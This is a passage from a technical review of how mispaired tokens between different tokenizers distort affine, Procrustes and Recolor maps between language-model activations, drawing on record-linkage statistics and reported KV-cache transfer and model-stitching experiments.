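The term $C\Sigma^{-1} x_i$ is the best linear prediction of $x_j$ from $x_i$, so the fitted map applies $W$ to a blend of the correct source activation, $x_i$, and a prediction of its neighbour, $x_j$.

Suppose a fraction $e$ of the pairs are wrong, and the activations at the correct and wrongly paired positions have correlation $\rho$ along some direction. Mispairing then multiplies the map along that direction by $1 - e(1-\rho)$. A direction that encodes the language of a text hardly changes from one token to the next, so $\rho$ is near 1 and the map barely shrinks. A direction that encodes the current token may have $\rho$ near 0, which makes the factor close to $1 - e$. If $\rho$ were 0.5 everywhere, a mispairing rate of 0.10 would shrink the map as much as pairing 5% of the tokens at random.

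Pairing a token with a neighbour of its correct match is therefore less harmful than pairing it at random, but it distorts the information that changes from token to token. That information matters most for a map that has to work at individual positions.

### Errors concentrate in certain kinds of text

Tokenizers disagree most about numbers, rare words, code and certain scripts, so mispairing rates differ between kinds of token. Let class $g$ make up a share $\pi_g$ of the tokens and have a mispairing rate of $e_g$, and let $\Sigma_g$ be the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ within the class. If the wrong partners are again unrelated,

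$$\hat W = W \Big( I - \sum_g \pi_g e_g \, \Sigma_g \Sigma^{-1} \Big)$$

If 5% of tokens are in numbers and half of these are paired wrongly, the overall mispairing rate is only 2.5%, and the formula for random mispairing predicts a loss of 0.06% on correct pairs. But a direction that varies only within numbers, such as one that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, shrinks by half. Along that direction, the map explains only 75% of what it should on correct pairs. An average over ordinary prose would barely change, but a stitched model might fail at arithmetic.

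If the wrong partner of a digit is usually another digit, the fitted map mainly loses information about which digit the token is. The average activation for digits stays roughly right, so the map can still convey that the token is a digit.

In the buoy data, linking by location causes more errors in some readings than in others, and the coefficients also changed unevenly. The sea temperature coefficient fell about 8%, from 0.844 to 0.774. The east–west wind coefficient fell by a third in size, from 0.056 to 0.037, and the north–south wind coefficient grew from 0.031 to 0.045.

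### Consistent errors can hide

Some rules make the same mistake every time, such as pairing Qwen3's token for a full stop and two newlines with GPT-2's plain full stop. GPT-2's activation there differs from the correct one, after the second newline, by some typical vector $\delta$. If such tokens make up a share $\pi_g$ of the text and their average centred source activation is $\mu_g$, the fit becomes

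$$\hat W = W + \pi_g \, \delta \, \mu_g^\top \Sigma^{-1}$$

The extra term adds a multiple of $\delta$ to any activation that resembles the end of a paragraph in Qwen3, so the map turns that activation into a state from which GPT-2 would predict another sentence.

Systematic pairing errors, unlike random ones, leave the test score high, because the test pairs contain the same mistake as the training pairs and the map predicts them well. Only testing on correct pairs would reveal the damage.

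In the extreme case, the faulty tokenizer offsets described earlier shift every pair in a text by one token, so $e = 1$. The fitted map is then $W C \Sigma^{-1}$, which makes the best linear guess of the neighbouring activation and translates that guess into the other model's space. Neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so the map could still score fairly well even though every pair is wrong.

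### Same-index pairing drifts

With same-index pairing, the mispairing rate depends on the length of the text. The indices match until the two tokenizers first split a window into different numbers of tokens. After that, every pair is wrong until an opposite difference happens to cancel the first.

The window counts from *CSD* allow a rough estimate of how often this cancelling happens. Gemma 3 has several tokens where Qwen3 has one in 4.87% of windows, and the reverse holds in 3.00%. Treat each of these as a shift of one token, independent of the others. The gap between the two lists is then a random walk that moves up slightly more often than down. The expected number of windows it spends at a gap of zero, over a text of any length, is

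$$\frac{1}{0.0487 - 0.0300} \approx 53$$

For Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the rates are 1.61% and 0.16%, which gives about 69 windows. In a text of 1,000 windows, about 95% of the pairs are wrong for Gemma and 93% for Llama. At 10,000 windows, both figures exceed 99%. The two results are close even though Llama's tokenizer agrees with Qwen3's on far more of the text, because its few disagreements nearly all go in the same direction and so rarely cancel.

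Cutting the texts short is only a partial fix. Even for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, the formula for a first disagreement implies that about one pair in six would be wrong in texts of 20 windows, and all the pairs would come from the beginnings of texts.

As wrong partners get farther from the correct positions, $C$ keeps only what is constant over hundreds of tokens, such as the language and the subject. The map then returns something close to the average target activation for that kind of text. This is consistent with the collapse that Yun and colleagues report for their same-index control.

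### Rotations are harder to distort

The orthogonal Procrustes method fits a rotation (or a reflection) instead of a general matrix. It needs activations of the same length in both models, and it minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - Q x_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I$$

*Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) gives the standard solution. The best rotation is $Q = U V^\top$, where $S_{yx} = U D V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $D$ diagonal with non-negative entries.

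Random mispairing multiplies $S_{yx}$ by $1-e$. This scales $D$ but leaves $U$ and $V$ unchanged, so the fitted rotation stays the same. A rotation also can't shrink its inputs. If the true relation is a rotation plus noise, the measured score still falls to $(1-2e)R$, even though the fitted rotation is exactly right. For $e = 0.10$ and $R = 0.70$, the score is 0.56, slightly below the least-squares map's 0.567.

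Clustered errors are more complicated. They multiply $S_{yx}$ by different amounts in different directions. If the true $W$ is itself a rotation and the wrong partners are unrelated, the solution still recovers it, because $S_{yx}$ is then $W$ times a symmetric positive definite matrix, and the Procrustes solution discards such a factor. Maps between real models are unlikely to be exact rotations. Take two uncorrelated source coordinates of equal variance and

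$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best rotation for this $W$ is 26.6 degrees clockwise. If the second coordinate varies only within numbers and half of the numbers have wrong partners, the second column of the fitted map halves and the best rotation becomes 18.4 degrees. Random errors at any rate below 1 would have left it at 26.6 degrees. Errors that always pair a token with the one before it can also change the best rotation, even when $W$ is itself a rotation, because $C$ is then not symmetric.

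These results hold when there are many pairs. In small samples, the wrong pairs also add noise. In *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons*, Yehezkel Lubin, Goldberger and Goldberg (2019) rotated nine random points in the plane and added one random pair. Both methods then missed the nine correct points, and least squares had the larger error. Least squares also had the larger error on 5,000 word vectors with 300 coordinates, and the error of both methods grew with the share of wrong pairs.

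Yun and colleagues' HeteroFold uses a map that combines both approaches. Their step, called Recolor, rescales each model's vectors so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, fits a rotation between the rescaled vectors, and then restores the target's variances and correlations:

$$A = \Sigma_x^{-1/2} \, Q \, \Sigma_y^{1/2}$$

The vectors are rows, so $A$ multiplies from the right. $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$ come from each model separately, so they don't depend on the pairing as long as the wrong pairs only shuffle the same vectors. $Q$ is a Procrustes rotation, so random mispairing doesn't change it. Random mispairing therefore doesn't change the map, including its constant, even though the map isn't limited to rotations.

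Recolor has a larger squared error than a least-squares map when the pairs are correct, because its outputs have the full variance of the target even where the source predicts it badly. If the source explains 70% of the variance in every direction, Recolor's $R^2$ on correct pairs is $2\sqrt{0.7} - 1 = 0.673$. A least-squares map has a higher $R^2$ until the mispairing rate reaches about 20%.

A map fitted to minimize squared error can still do poorly on a task, though. Mapping from Ministral-3-14B to Llama-3.1-8B with the same pairs and the same three source layers, Yun and colleagues got 4.6% on GSM8K with ridge regression and 62.8% with Recolor. Some of this gap may be due to shrinkage, since least squares reduces the variance of its outputs even when the pairing is perfect. But a different ridge method, with separate maps for each attention head and eight source layers, reached 53.3%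 in the same direction, so shrinkage can't be the only cause.

### Corrections from record linkage

Statisticians have studied this problem because government agencies and hospitals often merge files that lack a common identifier. In Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan's model, as Slawski and Ben-David describe it, record $i$ is paired with its own response with probability $q_{ii}$ and with record $j$'s response with probability $q_{ij}$.

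Lahiri and Larsen (2005), in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data*, derive an unbiased estimator for the case in which these probabilities are known. The idea is to regress each response on the predictors it can be expected to belong to, $\sum_j q_{ij} x_j$, instead of on $x_i$. Kim and Chambers (2009), in *Regression analysis under incomplete linkage*, use a simple version of the probabilities, in which errors occur only within blocks of $M$ records and all wrong partners in a block are equally likely:

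$$q_{ii} = 1-e, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e}{M-1}$$

For centred activations and large blocks, the expected predictor is close to $(1-e)x_i$, so the correction amounts to dividing the fitted map by $1-e$. In the example with $e = 0.10$, this would raise the score on correct pairs from 0.693 to 0.70. That gain hardly matters for most purposes, but the correction would also restore the length of steering vectors.

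The correction is risky when the errors aren't random. *Recent Developments and Open Problems in Post-Linkage Data Analysis* (Slawski, 2024) reports a simulation of a regression with one predictor. The table gives the bias in the estimated slope.

| Linkage errors depend on | No correction | Lahiri and Larsen | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither $x$ nor $y$ | −0.21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| $x$ | −0.17 | 0.033 | −0.01 |
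| $x$ and $y$ | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| other variables related to both | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

In the last row, the correction leaves almost twice as much bias as making no correction. Tokenization errors depend on the text, and the text determines both activations, so the first row probably doesn't apply to these errors.

The mixture model in the last column doesn't need known probabilities. Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, explain how to fit it. Each pair is either correct, in which case $y_i$ follows the regression, or wrong, in which case $y_i$ is a random draw from all the responses. With a constant mispairing rate, the method alternates between two steps:

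1. Compute the probability that each pair is correct, given the current map:

$$p_i = \frac{(1-e)\, f(y_i \mid x_i)}{(1-e)\, f(y_i \mid x_i) + e\, f(y_i)}$$

2. Refit the map by least squares with the weights $p_i$, and set $e$ to the average of $1 - p_i$.

The paper's printed formula for the probability of a mismatch gives the probability of a match. Bukke and Slawski also extend the model so that the mispairing rate can depend on $x$, which would suit pairing errors that occur mostly in numerals.

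### Robust estimators

Robust regression instead treats wrong pairs as outliers. Slawski and Ben-David give each pair its own correction term and penalise the size of these terms, so that most of them are zero. They note that this is equivalent to using Huber's loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones.

Slawski, Ben-David and Li (2019), in *A Two-Stage Approach to Multivariate Linear Regression with Sparsely Mismatched Data*, extend the method to responses with many coordinates, which is the case for activations. Leaving out scaling constants, the problem is

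$$\min_{W,\,b,\,\xi} \; \sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i - b - \xi_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \xi_i \rVert$$

For a fixed map, a pair whose error is shorter than $\lambda/2$ gets $\xi_i = 0$, so its full error counts in the fit. For a longer error, $\xi_i$ absorbs the excess, which limits how strongly any one pair can pull on the map. One can then drop the pairs with the largest $\xi_i$ before a final least-squares fit.

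In one example, a regression predicts the temperatures of 46 American cities in even-numbered months from those in odd-numbered months. It explained 0.73 of the variance with the correct data. Shuffling ten cities lowered this to about 0.4, close to the 0.45 that $(1-e)^2R$ predicts, and the robust method brought it back to 0.62. The method missed the swap of Milwaukee and Pittsburgh, whose climates are so similar that the swap hardly changed the fit. It also wrongly flagged Las Vegas, San Francisco and Seattle, which were paired correctly but which the regression fits badly.

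High-dimensional activations should make wrong pairs easier to find. Slawski and colleagues prove that recovering the right partners requires a much weaker signal when each response has many coordinates. But the fit also has to be good. A random wrong pair has an expected squared error of $(1+R)$ times the target's variance, compared with $(1-R)$ for a correct pair. The ratio between these errors is 5.7 at $R = 0.70$ but only 1.9 at $R = 0.30$. If the wrong partner's source activation has a correlation of 0.9 with the right one, the ratio at $R = 0.70$ falls to about 1.5. Such pairs would mostly escape detection, though they also distort the fit least.

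No robust method can correct for same-index pairing on long texts. Slawski and colleagues found that performance worsened noticeably once more than 30% of the pairs were wrong. Consistent errors can also look like a good fit. Robust methods exist for fitting rotations too. In a two-dimensional test in *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* (2025), outliers distorted the ordinary Procrustes fit, while a robust variant recovered the correct points almost exactly.

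Nobody seems to have applied these methods to activation maps between language models. The closest application is probably by Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues, who align word vectors that do not depend on context. They alternate between fitting a Procrustes rotation and keeping only the pairs that are more likely right than wrong. For English and Italian, the method kept the pair "dog" and "cane" and dropped the pair "dog" and "dog". It raised average translation accuracy from 32.6% to 33.7% for Finnish, from 48.2% to 48.9% for German, and hardly at all for Italian.

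Such methods are less necessary for tokens than for medical records, because byte offsets already show which positions end at the same place. A robust fit would be most useful as a check for software faults or for errors that an offset comparison misses. It would need several passes over the activations, whereas ordinary least squares needs one.

The main danger of filtering out suspected wrong pairs is that it can discard correct pairs on which the two models differ. When Yehezkel Lubin and colleagues aligned English word vectors from the 1900s with those from the 1990s, they paired every word with itself, and their method labelled 45.5% of the pairs as noise. These included "gay", whose meaning had changed, but also "wanting" and "starting". If a researcher also removes such pairs from the test set, the score rises and the test no longer shows those differences between the models.

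## Experiments that change only the pairing

The surest way to find out how much a pairing rule matters is to fit the same map twice on the same texts, changing only the rule. Yun and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced HeteroFold. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-14B-Instruct, which give six combinations of source and target.

Their maps connect keys and values, not residual streams. A transformer computes both from the residual stream at each position and layer, and the keys determine how much of each value later positions take in. In the tests, the target answers questions about a text that only the source has processed. The pairing problem is the same as for the residual stream, because the key and value at a position depend on the same text as the vector they come from. But the keys and values are smaller. In all three models, they each have 1,024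 numbers per position and layer, whereas Llama's residual stream has 4,096.

### Ridge maps under two pairing rules

The linear method in the comparison is KV Ridge, which *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* introduced for models that share a tokenizer. For each target layer, it picks the eight source layers that explain the most variance and fits a separate ridge regression for each attention head. Yun and colleagues wrote their own version because no public code existed. They fitted it on 1,600 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were passages and questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

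One version pairs tokens that have the same index. Fitting the map ignores the extra tokens in the longer list, and when the map is applied, any leftover target positions take the last source state. The other version pairs tokens at shared boundaries and uses an earlier source state where there is no match.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests with short questions. Each cell gives the score with same-index pairing, the score with shared-boundary pairing and, in brackets, the target's score when it reads the text itself.

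| Source and target | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen into Llama | 24.4 → 76.8 (82.8) | 30.4 → 61.4 (66.7) | 0.5 → 43.2 (85.7) | 51.4 → 59.6 (70.8) | 50.4 → 52.5 (65.8) |
| Ministral into Llama | 26.5 → 88.3 (82.8) | 25.6 → 68.6 (66.7) | 1.7 → 53.3 (85.7) | 51.6 → 65.6 (70.8) | 51.6 → 52.6 (65.8) |
| Llama into Qwen | 26.6 → 74.3 (87.8) | 31.1 → 61.3 (68.0) | 1.6 → 70.7 (90.1) | 36.9 → 44.5 (41.5) | 50.4 → 51.4 (55.1) |
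| Ministral into Qwen | 42.2 → 88.1 (87.8) | 44.3 → 71.7 (68.0) | 7.1 → 87.1 (90.1) | 37.5 → 45.1 (41.5) | 51.0 → 54.8 (55.1) |
| Qwen into Ministral | 26.5 → 84.1 (92.7) | 26.8 → 63.4 (75.6) | 1.7 → 60.2 (94.7) | 52.5 → 61.7 (68.3) | 51.1 → 53.1 (61.6) |
| Llama into Ministral | 22.7 → 75.1 (92.7) | 26.2 → 57.5 (75.6) | 1.0 → 48.0 (94.7) | 48.3 → 47.1 (68.3) | 51.4 → 54.9 (61.6) |

ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, nearly all with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Five of the six same-index maps do no better. With shared boundaries, every map scores at least 74%. The gains on GSM8K are even larger, and the Ministral-into-Qwen map nearly reaches Qwen's score from the text. Both tests have over a thousand questions, so sampling error is at most about 1.5 points.

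Results can exceed the bracketed score. Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, answers more ARC questions correctly from the keys and values of Ministral, which has 14 billion, than from its own.

The other two tests are less informative about pairing. On WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, the maps from either rule score barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four endings, even the same-index maps beat guessing, probably because the target can judge the endings by themselves when the context it receives is useless.

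Long texts are harder. Qasper has questions about research papers, LoCoMo has questions about long conversations, and QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories. QuALITY scores are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the answer and a reference answer and run from 0 to 100.

| Source and target | Qasper | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | QuALITY |
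|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen into Llama | 2.8 → 16.1 (44.6) | 0.7 → 34.0 (57.5) | 1.4 → 13.6 (52.3) | 25.2 → 54.6 (75.1) |
| Ministral into Llama | 2.7 → 19.1 (44.6) | 0.5 → 37.5 (57.5) | 0.3 → 39.1 (52.3) | 23.5 → 74.7 (75.1) |
| Llama into Qwen | 2.9 → 31.6 (43.1) | 0.9 → 25.1 (56.1) | 1.0 → 21.9 (38.9) | 26.9 → 59.6 (70.6) |
| Ministral into Qwen | 2.8 → 39.0 (43.1) | 1.5 → 48.2 (56.1) | 1.7 → 14.7 (38.9) | 25.4 → 73.2 (70.6) |
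| Qwen into Ministral | 2.2 → 7.8 (45.6) | 0.4 → 17.1 (64.6) | 1.4 → 9.3 (52.0) | 27.9 → 62.9 (83.3) |
| Llama into Ministral | 1.2 → 11.4 (45.6) | 0.3 → 13.3 (64.6) | 0.8 → 15.4 (52.0) | 23.8 → 55.7 (83.3) |

With same-index pairing, the target gets essentially no information about a long text. This fits the earlier estimate that, for similar tokenizers, more than nine in ten pairs are wrong after a thousand windows. Pairing at shared boundaries improves every score, but the results often stay far below the scores the target gets by reading the text. On HotpotQA, the maps into Ministral reach only about a fifth to a quarter of Ministral's own score.

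### Where the wrong pairs do their damage

The pairing rule determines which pairs KV Ridge is fitted on, which source layers it selects, and which source state each target position receives when the map is in use. If most pairs are wrong, the method probably selects the layers with the most slowly changing information, such as the subject of the text. The experiment changes all three at once, so it can't show which one matters most. One could separate these effects by fitting with one rule and using the map with the other, but Yun and colleagues don't report such a test.

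Their own map gives a hint. HeteroFold is affine too, but it fits a rotation between rescaled vectors, which random mispairing leaves unchanged. Yun and colleagues also ran it with same-index pairing, from Ministral to Llama:

| Map and pairing | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Qasper | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV Ridge, same index | 26.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23.5 |
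| HeteroFold, same index | 69.2 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 |
| HeteroFold, shared boundaries | 90.4 | 63.5 | 33.7 | 50.3 | 43.2 | 79.0 |

On the short ARC questions, HeteroFold keeps most of its performance, while KV Ridge drops to chance. A plausible explanation is that the bad pairs do little harm to HeteroFold's fit, and that the two token lists can't drift far apart over a short question when the map is applied. On long texts they do drift apart, and a good fit doesn't help. GSM8K questions are also short, but one wrong digit is enough to ruin an answer, and Llama's token boundaries differ most in numbers from those of models with one token per digit.

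This explanation is uncertain, because the wrong partners are neighbouring tokens rather than random ones. HeteroFold also combines attention heads, uses three source layers where KV Ridge uses eight, and adjusts the fitted map to produce the right attention and outputs in the target. Any of these differences could have contributed to the higher ARC score.

### Good pairing is not enough

Yun and colleagues gave the same two pairings to Dense Latent, a method that uses a small two-layer neural network instead of a linear map and also trains on text that the target generates. These are averages over the six directions:

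| Method and pairing | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Latent, same index | 29.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 25.1 |
| Dense Latent, shared boundaries | 31.6 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 29.2 |
| KV Ridge, same index | 28.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 25.4 |
| KV Ridge, shared boundaries | 81.1 | 60.4 | 29.2 | 63.5 |
| HeteroFold, shared boundaries | 83.7 | 71.4 | 45.4 | 69.8 |
| Target reads the text | 87.7 | 90.2 | 59.4 | 76.3 |

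Dense Latent gains little except on GSM8K, where its Qwen-into-Ministral score improves from 3.9 to 28.8. Correct pairing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for these methods.

Dense Latent's weakness has little to do with pairing, since it also appears between models with the same tokenizer. From Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-4B, where every pair is exact, it scored 25.6 on ARC-Challenge and 35.9 on GSM8K, while KV Ridge scored 90.6 and 89.7.

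How well Dense Latent works may also depend on who implements it. *Swarm Telepathy* tested both methods with an alignment that takes the tokenizers into account, and found the opposite order. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks:

| Source and target | KV Ridge | Dense Latent | *Swarm Telepathy*'s own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B into Qwen3 8B | 59.9 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 4B into Qwen2 7B | 41.0 | 47.3 | 68.1 |
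| Qwen3 4B into Llama 3 8B | 30.5 | 43.5 | 63.5 |

The two papers reach different conclusions about which method is better, but in both, neither method comes close to the best one across families, even with sensible pairing. In the middle row, Qwen2 and Qwen3 have the same vocabulary apart from special tokens, so pairing is exact on ordinary text, yet KV Ridge still scores 19 points lower than in the first row. Some of that loss comes from Qwen2 being a weaker model, but the method in the last column loses only 4 points between the same rows.

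The design of the map also has a large effect, even when the pairs are correct. From Ministral to Llama with shared boundaries, HeteroFold's GSM8K score dropped from 63.5 to 46.2 with one source layer instead of three, and to 26.7 when each attention head had its own map.

None of these experiments directly tests the prediction that mispairing reduces variance explained, because Yun and colleagues compare the pairings by task score. Variance explained and task score can disagree. With shared boundaries, KV Ridge reproduces the target's keys and values with a smaller squared error than HeteroFold, but it distorts the target's attention more and scores lower on most tasks.

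### Stitching with texts that both tokenizers split identically

In his master's thesis, Tedeschini changed the texts instead of the pairing rule. He stitched Llama 3 8B into Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B into Qwen2.5 3B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Gemma 2 2B. He placed the stitch roughly 70 to 80% of the way up each model.

He trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and fitted an affine layer from the first model's sparse features to the input of the second autoencoder's decoder, which turns features back into an activation. In a second design, he trained the encoder, affine layer and decoder together. Both designs contain the encoder's non-linearity, so neither is a plain affine map between activations. Training minimised the stitched model's next-token loss and kept both language models frozen.

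This method doesn't match activations, but it still pairs positions through the labels, because the stitched model reads the first model's tokens and has to predict the second model's. The thesis implies that the labels are matched by index. With Ministral-3 as the first model and Qwen3 as the second, the stitched model would then have to predict " result" right after " unbel".

Tedeschini kept only texts that both tokenizers split into identical tokens. Long texts rarely pass this test, so he shortened the texts from 128 tokens to 32. The thesis gives inconsistent figures for the filter, reporting both that it removed 30 to 40% of texts and that it kept 70 to 80%.

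With ordinary texts, the next-token loss was 6.3 to 7.1 for the affine layer and 4.5 to 7.3 for the single block. With aligned texts, the loss was 3.1 to 3.3 for both designs, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for the unmodified models. A loss of 6.3 corresponds to choosing among about 560 equally likely tokens, and 3.3 to choosing among about 26. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the models trained on aligned texts were also tested on aligned texts. On ordinary texts, their loss was 10.4 to 11.4, close to the 11.9 of a uniform guess over Qwen's vocabulary.

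That last result probably isn't a complete failure, although it looks like one. If the labels on ordinary texts are shifted, a model that confidently predicts the correct next word incurs a high loss. A model trained on shifted labels has learned to spread its probability widely, so its loss is lower.

The benchmarks give a fairer comparison because every version answers the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "One tokenizer" is a variant explained below.

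| Models and design | HellaSwag: ordinary texts | Aligned texts | One tokenizer | MMLU: ordinary texts | Aligned texts | One tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama into Gemma, affine | 29.3 | 37.5 | 42.4 | 23.0 | 28.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama into Gemma, block | 29.9 | 38.8 | 44.1 | 22.1 | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Llama into Qwen, affine | 46.0 | 65.3 | 45.0 | 22.9 | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| Llama into Qwen, block | 49.4 | 66.0 | 48.5 | 26.0 | 34.7 | 50.6 |
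| Qwen into Gemma, affine | 28.9 | 33.7 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen into Gemma, block | 29.6 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 26.6 |

On their own, Gemma scores 54.1 on HellaSwag and 51.6 on MMLU, and Qwen2.5 3B scores 70.8 and 63.7. Guessing scores 25 on both.

Training on aligned texts improved HellaSwag scores in all six rows, by 5 to 19 points, even though those models trained on at most a quarter as many tokens. The HellaSwag procedure has its own pairing error, because it scores each ending by matching the stitched model's predictions to the second model's tokens by index and cuts off whatever is left over. This should add noise to the scores, but the endings are short, so the positions probably don't drift far apart.

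MMLU avoids that problem because the answer is a single letter, which is one token in every vocabulary. Without alignment, the models score no better than guessing. With it, three of the four rows with Llama as the first model improve clearly, and Llama into Gemma scores higher than Gemma. But Qwen into Gemma never rises above guessing, and the two designs' scores differ by 28 points for Llama into Gemma. The thesis gives one score for each configuration, so some of these differences may come from random variation between training runs.

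The thesis supports the view that mispaired labels can ruin a stitch, but it is weaker evidence than Yun and colleagues' comparison because text length, text selection and the amount of training data changed along with the alignment.

### Decoding with the wrong vocabulary

The "one tokenizer" variant began as a configuration error. The stitched model must both read and predict the first model's tokens, although its last layers come from the second model. For example, if Llama is first and Qwen second, and the next token is number 500 in Llama's vocabulary, the stitched model must give the highest score to Qwen's output number 500, which normally stands for token 500 in Qwen's vocabulary. This works only if the second vocabulary is at least as large as the first.

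Using one token list for both inputs and labels removes the pairing problem. Surprisingly, the stitched models still beat guessing on HellaSwag in all six rows, and they match or exceed the aligned versions in the four rows with Gemma as the second model. Some of their generated text is fluent. Given the prompt "Italy is the", the Llama-into-Qwen model continued with "11th largest economy in the world and the 6th largest in Europe." For other prompts, the output ended in fragments of web code. Sometimes the model output a token ID that isn't in Llama's vocabulary, and the program crashed.

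The Llama and Qwen vocabularies both derive from OpenAI's, so many of the most common tokens probably have the same ID in both. This may partly explain the results for that pair, but it can't explain the results with Gemma.

Tedeschini also compared the states that the stitching layer produces with the second model's natural states for the same tokens. The two sets of states formed separate clusters, which moved closer together only towards the last layers. The stitching layer had therefore learned to produce different activations that still made the frozen layers give the desired output, which is the risk of fitting on output probabilities noted earlier.

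### Shuffling every position

Dravid and colleagues' shuffling control makes the most extreme change to the pairing by destroying it. Shuffling leaves each neuron with the same set of values, so the 20 to 100 matches that remained must come from the distribution of those values or from chance. That is very few for models with 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. With correct pairing, the number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7.

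They also tried networks with random weights and found few matches there as well. That control shows that the matches come from training.

The shuffle says little about small pairing errors. If a fraction $e$ of the positions have random partners, the correlation between any two neurons shrinks from $r$ to

$$(1-e)\,r$$

on average, the same attenuation as for an affine map. But Dravid and colleagues only look for each neuron's best match, and shrinking all correlations by the same factor doesn't change which one is largest. With 10 million tokens, chance correlations are tiny, so the method could probably tolerate a high rate of random mispairing before it lost many matches. Errors concentrated in numbers or code would hurt more, because they would weaken the neurons that respond to those.

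### Last token, average or anchors only

No published experiment appears to fit one residual-stream map under the three rules that researchers choose between: the last token of each window, the average over the window, and anchors alone. The closest results come from related problems, and they don't agree.

Ognev and colleagues fitted ridge maps between the residual streams of their four models on 1.7 million positions, always using the last token of each window. The maps explained 61.0% of the variance on average over the twelve directions, but there is no result for a different choice of token to compare this with.

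*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) comes closest to testing anchors. It compares how models represent individual words by looking at each word's nearest neighbours. The results remained "consistent" when the comparison was restricted to words that are a single token in each model. This is mildly reassuring about using only anchors, but the comparison uses neither a fitted map nor running text.

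As described earlier, Li and colleagues got better results from the last token than from averaging when they matched two vocabularies. But *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* compared language models with vision models and found that averaging over all the tokens a language model generated gave the closest agreement, ahead of any single token. An image corresponds to a whole description, not to one point in it, so this result has little bearing on pairing inside a word.

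One reason for the gap may be that the three rules usually select the same pairs. In *CSD*'s window counts, 98% of the windows between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 have one token on each side, where all three rules agree, so changing the rule would hardly affect an average score over English prose. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 would be a better test, because over 9% of their windows have more than one token on at least one side. Testing on code or Hindi would be better still.

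The comparison would also need a common test set. Averaging removes some of the variation in the target activations, so a map that predicts averages can score higher without being more accurate at any one position. A fair test would score all three maps on last tokens, separately for anchors and for longer windows. Ognev and colleagues have 4 million windows, of which about 280,000 contain several tokens in at least one model. They kept only the activation at the last token of each window, so they could compare anchors with all windows using their existing data but would have to run the models again to test averaging.

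## Telling pairing error from real differences between models

A map between two model families can fit badly for four reasons:

1. **Wrong pairs.** The two activations come from different stretches of text, as when Qwen3's " result" is matched with Ministral-3's "iev".
2. **Correct pairs, different tokenizers.** Both models have read the same text, but the cutting has affected their states. After the "12" in a longer sum, only Llama's state contains the hint that the number is over.
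3. **Different features.** One model has learned something that the other hasn't. A large model may recognise the name of a minor politician that a small one treats as any other name.
4. **A relation that is not linear.** The source activation contains everything needed to predict the target activation, but no affine map can extract it.

Some of this can be separated with a formula. Let $f(x)$ be the best possible prediction of the target activation $y$ from the source activation $x$, by any function at all, and let $V$ be the variance of $y$. On correct pairs, the share of variance that the best affine map leaves unexplained is

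$$1 - R^2 = \frac{E\lVert y - f(x) \rVert^2}{V} + \frac{E\lVert f(x) - (Wx+b) \rVert^2}{V}$$

The first term is error from information that $x$ lacks, and the second is error from non-linearity. A researcher can estimate the second by training a flexible network on the same pairs and measuring how much it improves on the affine map. Different tokenizers and different features both add to the first term. No regression on the same pairs can separate their contributions, so that takes an experiment that changes the tokenizer or the model. Wrong pairs add a loss beyond these two terms.

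### Token overlap and the quality of stitched text

Gorbett and Jana's results seem to show that the performance of joined models depends almost entirely on the tokenizer. They joined pairs of models with final-layer maps and gave the pairs 100 everyday instructions. Two large language models graded the answers from 1 to 10. Large models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7.

Over 23 pairs of larger models, the score correlated with the exact token match rate at $r = 0.898$ and with the Jaccard index of the vocabularies at $r = 0.822$. Every pair that joined Gemma to another family failed, with no score above 1.8, and Gorbett and Jana put this down to Gemma's tokenizer. These are some of the pairs:

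| Source and target | Exact match rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo into Apertus 8B | 1.000 | 4.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3 8B | 0.925 | 4.47 |
| Mistral NeMo into Qwen2.5 14B | 0.672 | 4.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B into Apertus 8B | 0.672 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B into Mistral NeMo | 0.672 | 1.86 |
| Mistral NeMo into Llama 3 8B | 0.637 | 4.21 |
| Mistral NeMo into Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 4B into Gemma 3 27B | 0.227 | 1.31 |
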